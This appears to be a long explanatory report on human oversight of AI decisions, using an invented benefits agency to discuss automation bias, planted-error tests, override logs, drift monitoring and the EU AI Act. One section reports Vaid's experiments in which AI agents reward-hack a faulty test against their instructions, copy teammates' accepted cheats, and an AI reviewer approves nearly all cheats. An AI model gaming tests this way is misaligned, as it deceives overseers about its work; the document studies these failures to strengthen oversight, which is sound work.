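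The effect may depend on whether people can correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff repeated this kind of search in 2007 but let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They argued that people had often seen the rare target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Reading a benefits file takes longer than pressing a key, so some misses there probably have other causes. Still, the result is another reason to hold refusals for a day and let caseworkers reopen them.

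Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021, final version 2023) tested for automation bias in public decisions with experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Two further studies, one with 904 participants and one with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

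The second study also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed a low prediction 12.3% of the time when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and 8.6% of the time otherwise. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants in the third study did not show selective adherence. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful, so it is unclear whether officials elsewhere would do as well.

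These results conflict with the 2010 review less than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, while the earlier experiments mostly asked whether people catch a machine's mistakes. A caseworker could defer equally to software and to a senior colleague and still approve too many bad drafts. The Dutch participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas a hurried caseworker would have to find it.

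Unlike older alarms and scores, chatbots can argue for their answers. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran the study, call this "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In their first experiment, people with access to a correct chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone, while those with access to a wrong one scored about 15 points lower.

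On those figures, a chatbot that is right more than about three times in eight would raise the average score. An agency's overall accuracy could therefore improve while its staff became worse at catching the remaining errors. The same article describes a Princeton study from February, in which a popular chatbot's default responses made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. That finding is a reason to doubt one popular remedy, letting the caseworker ask the AI agent to explain its draft. An explanation may help if it points to a document the caseworker can open, but one that only restates the case for refusal will probably make a wrong draft more persuasive.

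### Approving less and interrupting more

Experiments usually last about an hour, but an institution needs to know what people do after months with the same system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence from Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. By default, users must approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch this off. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% among users after 750 sessions.

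Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

This could mean that oversight is weakening. People may grow used to an agent that usually works, stop checking its actions and notice only the mistakes that happen to catch their eye. Approval also seems less common on the hardest tasks. Across Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Not every interruption corrects an error, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users had received enough help to continue alone.

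Anthropic favours a different reading, that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching for problems. A programmer who has approved forty harmless steps may pay less attention to the forty-first than one who steps in only when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, so some of the checking had moved to the agent.

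Both readings fit the figures because the study did not measure how many errors got past the users. The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses, since people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default to suit their preferences. The rise in interruptions is good evidence that experienced users were still watching, but weaker evidence that they were catching the important errors.

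A benefits agency should be slow to copy how programmers review a machine's work. Programmers can run the code and often see it fail within minutes, but a caseworker who approves a refusal of benefits may never find out it was wrong, and so has little chance to learn when to step in.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that September.

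*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

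CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source said the episode "almost started a war", a personal judgement about what China would have done.

The officials who stopped the boarding had what a reviewer needs: the underlying intelligence, enough skill to see that it did not support the report, and the power to halt an operation already under way. Someone who saw only the finished report could judge its wording and format, which were both fine, so more readers of that report would not have helped much. It would probably have helped to mark which statements came from a chatbot and to have someone who had not used it check the original intelligence before any aircraft took off.

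One near miss is not enough to judge how reliable this kind of check is. If officials always examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though late, but if someone happened to have doubts that day, the next false report may get through. Schuler also relays CNN's finding that different parts of the American military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

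### Planting errors

An institution can find out how often its reviewers catch mistakes by putting known errors in the cases they review. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

The benefits agency could copy 200 closed claims, change the names and dates, and give each a draft decision with one serious error. Some drafts should wrongly refuse a claim and others wrongly pay one. Testers can take the errors from past appeals and random samples, since invented errors may be easier to spot. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of benefits AI, drew on a workshop of advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts. A similar group from outside the agency could tell testers which mistakes hurt claimants most. The agency must block the test claims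 from producing real letters or payments.

The planted errors must also be rare. If one draft in ten suddenly contained a mistake, caseworkers would become more alert than usual and the test would overstate how well they normally catch errors. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Suppose the model normally gets about 100 drafts wrong each day. Adding 20 planted errors a day for ten working days raises the share of wrong drafts only from 1% to 1.2%, and each caseworker sees one about every two and a half days. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests and that testers write the planted errors, but not when the tests take place.

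If caseworkers catch 120 of the 200, their catch rate is 60%. Chance affects this figure, because another 200 errors would give a slightly different result. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If reviewers catch 60% of 200 planted errors, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the agency divides the errors into four types with 50 of each, the margin for a type with the same catch rate grows to about 14 points. Reducing the margin for the whole office to 3 points would take roughly 1,000 planted errors.

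The test is a poor measure of any one caseworker, who receives only four planted errors. Even if all 50 caseworkers were equally good, about nine of them would catch one or none of their four by chance. Managers should therefore not use the test to discipline anyone. If they do, caseworkers will start looking for planted errors and warning one another about them, and the catch rate will no longer show how well they review ordinary cases.

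A high catch rate doesn't show that review reduces errors, since a caseworker who rejected every draft would catch every error. If 100 of 10,000 drafts a day are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of them, they prevent 60 errors. But if they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct drafts, they create 99 new ones, and the agency would make fewer errors without review. On these figures, review reduces total errors only if caseworkers overturn fewer than about 0.6% of correct drafts. The minister may still prefer review if it mostly prevents wrongful refusals and mostly creates wrongful payments, because the agency considers wrongful refusals worse.

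To measure how much the draft influences caseworkers, which planted errors do not reveal, the agency can give the same real claims to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers and show the draft to only one group. Suppose caseworkers disagree with the draft in 8% of claims when they decide without it, but in only 2% when they see it. The draft is then changing the decision in about 6% of claims. An independent reviewer with the full file can establish whether it makes those decisions better or worse.

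### Reading an override log

An override log records each time a person departs from a machine's recommendation. Managers often rely on the log alone because it costs much less than planting errors. They then repeat the contractor's mistake of reading a high approval rate as accuracy, while critics wrongly take the same rate as proof that staff approve everything. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 10,000 drafts and override 200, or 2%.

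| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful staff | 200 | 190 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor model, hurried staff | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 840 |
| Accurate model, staff who override at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

The same difficulty applies to AI agents. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of an agent's requests for permission. Whether that was careless depends on how many of the requests were unsafe.

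To tell the offices apart, managers need to estimate how many drafts were wrong before caseworkers reviewed them. They can do this by planting errors or by having a random sample independently reviewed. The sample must include drafts that caseworkers approved, because a log of overrides leaves out every error they missed.

The log is more useful if it also records which documents the caseworker opened, how long they spent, why they disagreed with the draft and whether anyone later reversed the decision. A caseworker who approves a draft after four seconds without opening the file has not reviewed it. If one caseworker overrides 6% of drafts and a colleague with similar claims overrides none, someone should read a few of each person's files before deciding who is right. If overrides nearly stop in the last hour of the day, that suggests caseworkers are rushing to meet a quota.

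Time records have limits too. Once caseworkers learn that managers look for short reviews, some will leave the file open while they make coffee.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

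Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk, so the invented agency would fall under these rules if it were in the EU. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and, for certain weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the appropriate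 level of judgment may vary with the weapon and the situation. Because the directive concerns weapons, it would not by itself have required anyone to check a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo.

Neither text sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A supplier could argue that it satisfies Article 14 by giving caseworkers a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, although the 2010 review found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. A regulator could reply that the article requires effective oversight and ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors. The regulator's interpretation seems closer to the article's purpose.

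Green (2021) found this weakness well beyond Europe. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that human review can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of review works, and then obtain democratic public approval before adopting the algorithm.

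Green's proposal would take time, and a public body could approve a bad system as easily as a good one. But it would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before the benefits agency let its AI agent draft refusals, it would have to run a trial with planted errors and publish the result. If caseworkers caught 60%, the public's representatives would have to decide whether to accept a system in which two wrong drafts in five get through.

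## How to monitor for gradual drift

An agency can use a trial with planted errors to measure how well its caseworkers review drafts in one fortnight, but not whether they will review them as well a year later. Caseworkers, supervisors and engineers all make small changes to how they work, and disaster researchers have explained in several ways how such changes build up. The explanations differ on what changes and why nobody notices, so each gives the agency something different to measure.

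### Warnings that nobody recognises

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and concluded in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters usually follow an "incubation period". During this period, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate, but those beliefs lead people to overlook or misread them. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Residents had complained about the heap, but the coal industry thought of danger as something underground. On Turner's account, a disaster can incubate without anyone changing their behaviour, because the hazard can grow while the organisation's beliefs about it stay the same.

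The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different mechanism, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from their own safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to treat the departure as normal. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and NASA had not expected the gas to erode them.

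The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to erosion of the rings that sealed the booster joints. In March 1984 they accepted it. They had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring had held with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985 a ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. NASA's booster manager then imposed a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur, but he waived it for six flights in a row.

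One of the safety checks probably made the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by pressurizing them, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. When they doubled the test pressure in the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and it reached 88% after they doubled the pressure again. Managers knew about the holes but wanted proof that the rings could seal.

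NASA's reporting system made the trend in O-ring damage harder to see. It tracked only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so damage that had happened before could drop out of the reports. An 18-page analysis mentioned cold weather, but the one-page summary chart shown at the most senior review left it out. The Commission found that the people who approved the Challenger launch did not know the O-rings' recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed launching.

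The Commission concluded that managers had accepted a growing risk because they had got away with it before. Vaughan argued that following procedure had led them to sincerely believe the launch was safe, and rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The record largely supports her, since engineers presented the erosion at one formal review after another. But nobody reported the launch constraint to the next level of management, which clearly broke NASA's rules.

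### The flights missing from the plot

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The participants had a plot of the seven flights on which heat had damaged rings in the boosters' field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest of these flights had the most damaged rings, but one of the warmest had two, so the points formed a rough U. The participants concluded that the flight history showed no evidence that temperature affected the damage, although some engineers believed on physical grounds that it did.

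The plot left out every flight without damage because the people who used it thought those flights gave no useful information. The Commission added them to the plot, which then showed damaged rings on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage, out of 24, would include the four coldest.

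In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 of the earlier launches (the boosters from one other flight had sunk at sea) to estimate the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure is uncertain, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F and the estimate assumes that the trend continued for another 22 degrees, but that uncertainty was also a reason to wait.

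The benefits agency could make the same mistake by studying only its errors. Suppose reviewers sample 1,000 self-employed claimants and 9,000 employees, and find 20 wrongful refusals in each group. The self-employed were nine times as likely to be wrongly refused, but the error counts alone would not show this.

### Pressure from cost and workload

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen attributed drift to the pressures on people at work. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers demand efficiency to keep the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to work to keep their workload bearable. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the two pressures favour those that save money or effort. The work therefore tends to migrate towards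 the safety boundary, even if nobody wants to take more risk.

Backup safeguards can make this migration harder to notice. If one person skips a check, the other checks usually prevent any harm, so they see no bad result. But how much each person can safely skip depends on what everyone else is skipping. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People in separate departments and organisations had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how their decisions would combine.

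Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If managers widen the safety margin, people may adapt and use it up. A safety campaign works only while it keeps countering the other pressures. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns his account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift he described. This result makes the mechanism more plausible but does not show how often real organisations follow it.

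### When groups drift apart

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of the American radar aircraft responsible for controlling the airspace did not intervene. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered it, but helicopter crews had long been going in earlier. They also kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for aircraft outside the area. These practices rarely mattered, because helicopters and fighters seldom needed to work together. That morning the fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them, received no consistent friendly signal, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

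Williams and Yampolskiy quote Snook's definition of practical drift as the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". Each group adapts the rules sensibly to its own work but assumes the others still follow them as written. The danger appears when events suddenly force the groups to depend on one another. In Rasmussen's account, by contrast, the whole system moves towards a common boundary.

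The safety researcher Sidney Dekker put more weight on how each step leads to the next. In *Drift into Failure* (2011) he describes organisations under lasting competitive pressure that make one small adaptation after another, each easy to justify by comparison with the last. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing 88 people, after a badly greased screw mechanism in its tail wore out. The airline's mechanics greased these mechanisms every 700 flight hours in 1985, but by 1996 several extensions had raised the interval to about 2,550 hours. This case can be explained without the complicated interactions of Perrow's normal accidents.

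| Account | What changes | Why people miss it | What the benefits agency could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner: incubation | The hazard, while beliefs about it stay the same | Warnings do not fit those beliefs | Complaints that fit none of its categories |
| Vaughan: normalised deviance | The standard of what is acceptable | Earlier departures did no visible harm | Every waiver and every raised limit |
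| Rasmussen: migration | Work, towards the edge of safety | Other safeguards hide each omission | How well each check works on its own |
| Snook: practical drift | Local practice, away from written rules | Groups rarely depend on one another | How each team really works, compared with the manual |
| Dekker: drift into failure | The whole organisation, in small steps | People compare each step with the last | Total change since the original baseline |

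Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. All five accounts rely heavily on organisations that had already suffered a disaster, which invites hindsight bias. People seldom investigate organisations that adapted in similar ways without harm. So the accounts are more useful for deciding what to monitor than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

### Normalised deviance among AI developers

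Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a paper from September, apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and argue that all four are at work in these companies:

- **Production pressure:** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, means that people who want to delay a release must prove it unsafe.
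- **False assurance from past success:** Developers treat good test results and a release without incident as evidence that the next, more capable system will be safe too.
- **Structural secrecy:** Safety researchers work apart from product teams and senior managers, so their findings may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weakening of independent oversight:** Companies write their own safety policies, carry out the tests and enforce the results.

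Barkett and colleagues compare the last mechanism to the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which Boeing's own employees did on the American regulator's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full evidence of normalised deviance becomes available only after a disaster, so they can show that conditions in AI companies are consistent with it but not that it is happening. Researchers' resignations and revised safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI system is a warning at all, whereas engineers can measure an eroded O-ring. AI companies also discuss their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They also admit to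 partly conflating companies with states.

Barkett and colleagues' most useful suggestion is a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. Its policy revisions should follow new information about safety if it is learning, whereas if it is normalising deviance they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and become more permissive. Barkett and colleagues have not yet run this test and call it only partial. The benefits agency could try it on its own records by listing the dates on which it relaxed a limit or shortened a check. If most fall in weeks with a high backlog, and few follow new evidence about errors, the minister should ask why.

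### How cheating spread among AI agents

Drift among people usually takes months or years, but AI agents that share their work can pick up a bad practice much faster. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

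When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which listed the code each teammate had submitted and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated. Another experiment traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

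Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why changing the label alone changed behaviour. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied a rejected cheat.

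Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests and honest agents have had a chance to object.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared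 with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Whether agents keep cheating seems to depend heavily on what they can still see.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. About four in five of Vaid's agents ran on a single model. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating begins to spread this way in ordinary use.

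The benefits agency would create similar conditions if it let its AI agent use recently approved drafts as examples. If one of those drafts refused a claim as "incomplete" on day 13 to meet the deadline, later drafts might copy it, and the practice could be widespread by the time of a monthly audit. The agency should show the agent only drafts that an independent reviewer has checked against the full file, and should sample the agent's new drafts every day.

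### Choosing what to measure

A monitoring plan should cover practice as well as outcomes. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, explain why with the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. If the operator loosens the limits on how far it may stray from the centre line, so that more aircraft can use the runway, and no accident follows, the operator may believe nothing has changed although the risk has risen. The approved risk might be one aircraft leaving the side of the runway in a million journeys. Even at ten times that rate, an airport would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100,000 journeys without such an accident.

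Denney and Pai build each indicator from a quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, such as "no more than y failures of the backup system in n journeys". They attach indicators to individual safeguards as well as to the accident itself. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) repeats Nancy Leveson's lesson that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, and that people can detect this from leading indicators before any loss occurs.

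At the benefits agency, the most useful indicator of practice is probably the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch. Suppose 2% of drafts wrongly refuse a claim and caseworkers catch 60% of these, so 0.8% of claims are wrongly refused. If the catch rate falls steadily to 30% over a year, wrongful refusals rise to 1.4%, though the software is no worse. By six months the catch rate would be 45%, and two tests of 200 planted errors each, one at the start and one then, would usually be enough to show the drop.

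The override log can show whether caseworkers are opening the full file less often. The agency could also record how many documents the AI agent receives and how many exceptions managers grant. Staff reports of near misses can help, but Dobbe notes that people stop reporting if the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear someone will use the report against them.

### Fixing the baseline

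The agency needs a baseline that nobody can quietly change. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department changed core assumptions in an internal stress test model after it showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when depositors withdrew their money.

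A routine baseline update can have the same effect even if no one means to hide bad news. If wrongful refusals rise from 0.8% to 1.4% over a year and the agency then resets its baseline to that year's average, the new baseline will be about 1.1%, and much of the increase will be missing from the next year's chart.

The agency should give a dated copy of the baseline, the definitions and the sampling method to an outside body, such as the national audit office. If the minister approves a new limit, staff should add it to the chart as a second line and keep the first. The agency can also keep a fixed set of several hundred old claims, which the contractor must not use for training, and run them through the current software every month. Because the claims stay the same, any change in the results beyond the AI agent's ordinary variation between runs must come from the software or its settings.

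### What 400 files a month can reveal

Suppose wrongful refusals start at 0.8% of claims and rise by 0.05 percentage points a month. They reach the minister's 1% limit after four months and 1.4% after twelve. By then the agency has wrongly refused about 8,100 more people than it would have at the old rate.

Each month someone outside the office draws 400 decided claims at random, and independent reviewers check them against the full files. They will find an average of 3.2 wrongful refusals at the old rate and 5.6 after a year of drift. Random variation can easily obscure this difference in a single month's sample. Reviewers would find five or more wrongful refusals in about one month in five at the old rate, and five or fewer about half the time after a year of drift.

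A common rule in quality control is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its expected value. For n files and an error rate p, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)) = √(400 × 0.008 × 0.992) ≈ 1.8,

so the alarm goes off at nine wrongful refusals. After a year of drift, a single month's audit has only an 11% chance of finding that many.

The weakness of this rule is that it forgets every earlier month. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum chart. Each month the agency adds the number of wrongful refusals to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero. If x is this month's count and the allowance is 4, then

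new total = max(0, old total + x − 4).

The allowance lies between the 3.2 expected at the old rate and the 5.6 expected after a year of drift, so the total usually falls back towards zero while nothing has changed and grows under drift as small excesses accumulate.

Suppose the first ten monthly audits find 3, 4, 2, 5, 4, 6, 3, 6, 5 and 7 wrongful refusals. No month reaches nine. The running total goes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 8, so an alarm set at 5 sounds in month nine and one set at 8 sounds in month ten. The table compares the rules across many possible random sequences of audit results.

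| Alarm rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Chance of an alarm within 12 months of drift | Month by which an alarm is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in a single month | About one in 15 years | 45% | 13 |
| Running total reaches 8 | About one in 16 years | 69% | 11 |
| Running total reaches 5 | About one in 4 years | 89% | 8 |

The running total set at 8 is much more likely than the single-month rule to catch the drift within a year, with almost the same rate of false alarms. It would still miss the drift for the whole year nearly a third of the time.

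*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* presents a framework for choosing the best threshold for a warning, and the agency can do a rough version of the calculation itself. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 typically brings the alarm forward by three months. If the agency then fixed the cause at once, it would spare about 3,000 people a wrongful refusal. The change would also add about three false alarms every 16 years, each of which might occupy a small team for a fortnight. The lower threshold looks well worth using for this indicator. But if the agency charted 20 indicators with the same false-alarm rate, it would have about five false alarms a year and staff might begin to ignore them, so it should keep the low thresholds for the few indicators that matter most.

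Better samples also make drift easier to detect. Checking 4,000 files would give a single month's audit a more than 80% chance of catching a year's drift, but at 12 minutes a file it would take 800 hours a month instead of 80. The agency could improve detection without extra work by drawing all 400 files from refusals, because the audit is looking for wrongful refusals. If a fifth of claims end in refusal, reviewers should find 16 errors a month at the old rate and 28 after a year of drift. The single-month rule would then catch the drift a little over half the time. The agency would need a separate sample of payments to find wrongful payments.

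### After an alarm

Before looking for a cause, the agency should check that the audit itself has not changed. Reviewers' standards can drift too, for example by becoming stricter about missing documents. The agency can test for this by mixing some files from the first month in with new ones and checking whether reviewers judge them the same way as before.

If the rise is real, investigators should compare error rates across types of claim, teams and software versions, including the correct decisions that NASA's plot would have left out. They can then trace several wrongful refusals back through each handover. They can start with the last month in which the chart's running total stood at zero, which is a rough estimate of when the trouble began. In the example, this is month three, but the drift had started earlier, so they should also look at changes made some months before.

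The agency should decide in advance what it will do when an alarm is raised. Kroll and colleagues point out that being allowed to raise a concern does not prevent a bad outcome, and that it matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. At NASA, the manager who imposed a launch constraint could also waive it before each flight. At the benefits agency, an alarm might automatically stop further changes to the software and double the sample of refusals until investigators report to the minister. If she decides to carry on without a correction, she should give her reasons in writing, and the baseline should stay the same.

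## How to tell gradual drift from abrupt failure

Once investigators have confirmed that wrongful refusals rose, they have to find out whether the agency drifted or something broke. People often confuse how fast the outcome changed with how fast its causes built up. If a dam weakens for thirty years and then bursts in an afternoon, someone who saw only the flood would call it a sudden failure.

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2003) stresses that many important social processes unfold very slowly, and uses natural disasters to show how causes and effects can each be fast or slow. A tornado forms and does its damage quickly. An earthquake also does its damage within minutes, but the strain behind it builds for centuries. A meteorite strikes in a moment, though the extinctions that follow may take far longer. Global warming is slow in both respects.

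| Causes built up | Outcome changed | Example at the benefits agency | Would the same trigger have done the same harm two years earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly (tornado) | Quickly | A faulty software update wrongly refuses hundreds of people a day | Yes |
| Slowly (earthquake) | Quickly | Caseworkers gradually stop opening files, and then a faulty update gets past them | No, because they would have caught more of the errors |
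| Quickly (meteorite) | Slowly | The agency stops training new caseworkers, and skills fade as older staff retire | Yes, the same slow decline would have begun two years sooner |
| Slowly (global warming) | Slowly | A dozen small adjustments each add a few errors | No, because the latest adjustment would have done little without the others |

The question in the last column is a counterfactual test. *Context and causal mechanisms* (Falleti and Lynch, 2009) argues that, in political science, the outcome a mechanism produces also depends on its context. The test imagines the same trigger at an earlier date, which keeps the mechanism but changes the context. If the harm would have been smaller then, something in the context had been getting worse.

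An agency that keeps old versions of its software can run part of this test instead of imagining it. Staff install the version and settings from two years ago on a test system, apply the same trigger and count the wrong drafts. They cannot repeat the human review as it was then, but old results from planted errors show how well caseworkers reviewed drafts at the time.

Suppose a faulty update drafts 500 wrongful refusals a day. Caseworkers now catch 30% of them, so 350 letters go out. Two years ago they caught 60%, and 200 letters would have gone out. Climate scientists make a similar comparison when they ask how much warming contributed to the risk of a heatwave. If p₁ is the probability of the heatwave in today's climate and p₀ its probability without warming, the fraction they attribute to warming is

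1 − p₀/p₁.

With the number of wrongful letters in place of the probabilities, the fraction is 1 − 200/350, or about 43%. That share of the harm depended on the decline in review. All of the harm, not just the other 57%, depended on the update, because none of these letters would have gone out without it. The agency has to fix both the update and the decline in review.

The answer can also depend on the date the investigator picks. At Knight Capital, the same botched installation two years earlier would probably have caused a similar loss, because the dangerous code had been in place since 2005. A weakness can be old without getting worse, so it is worth trying several dates.

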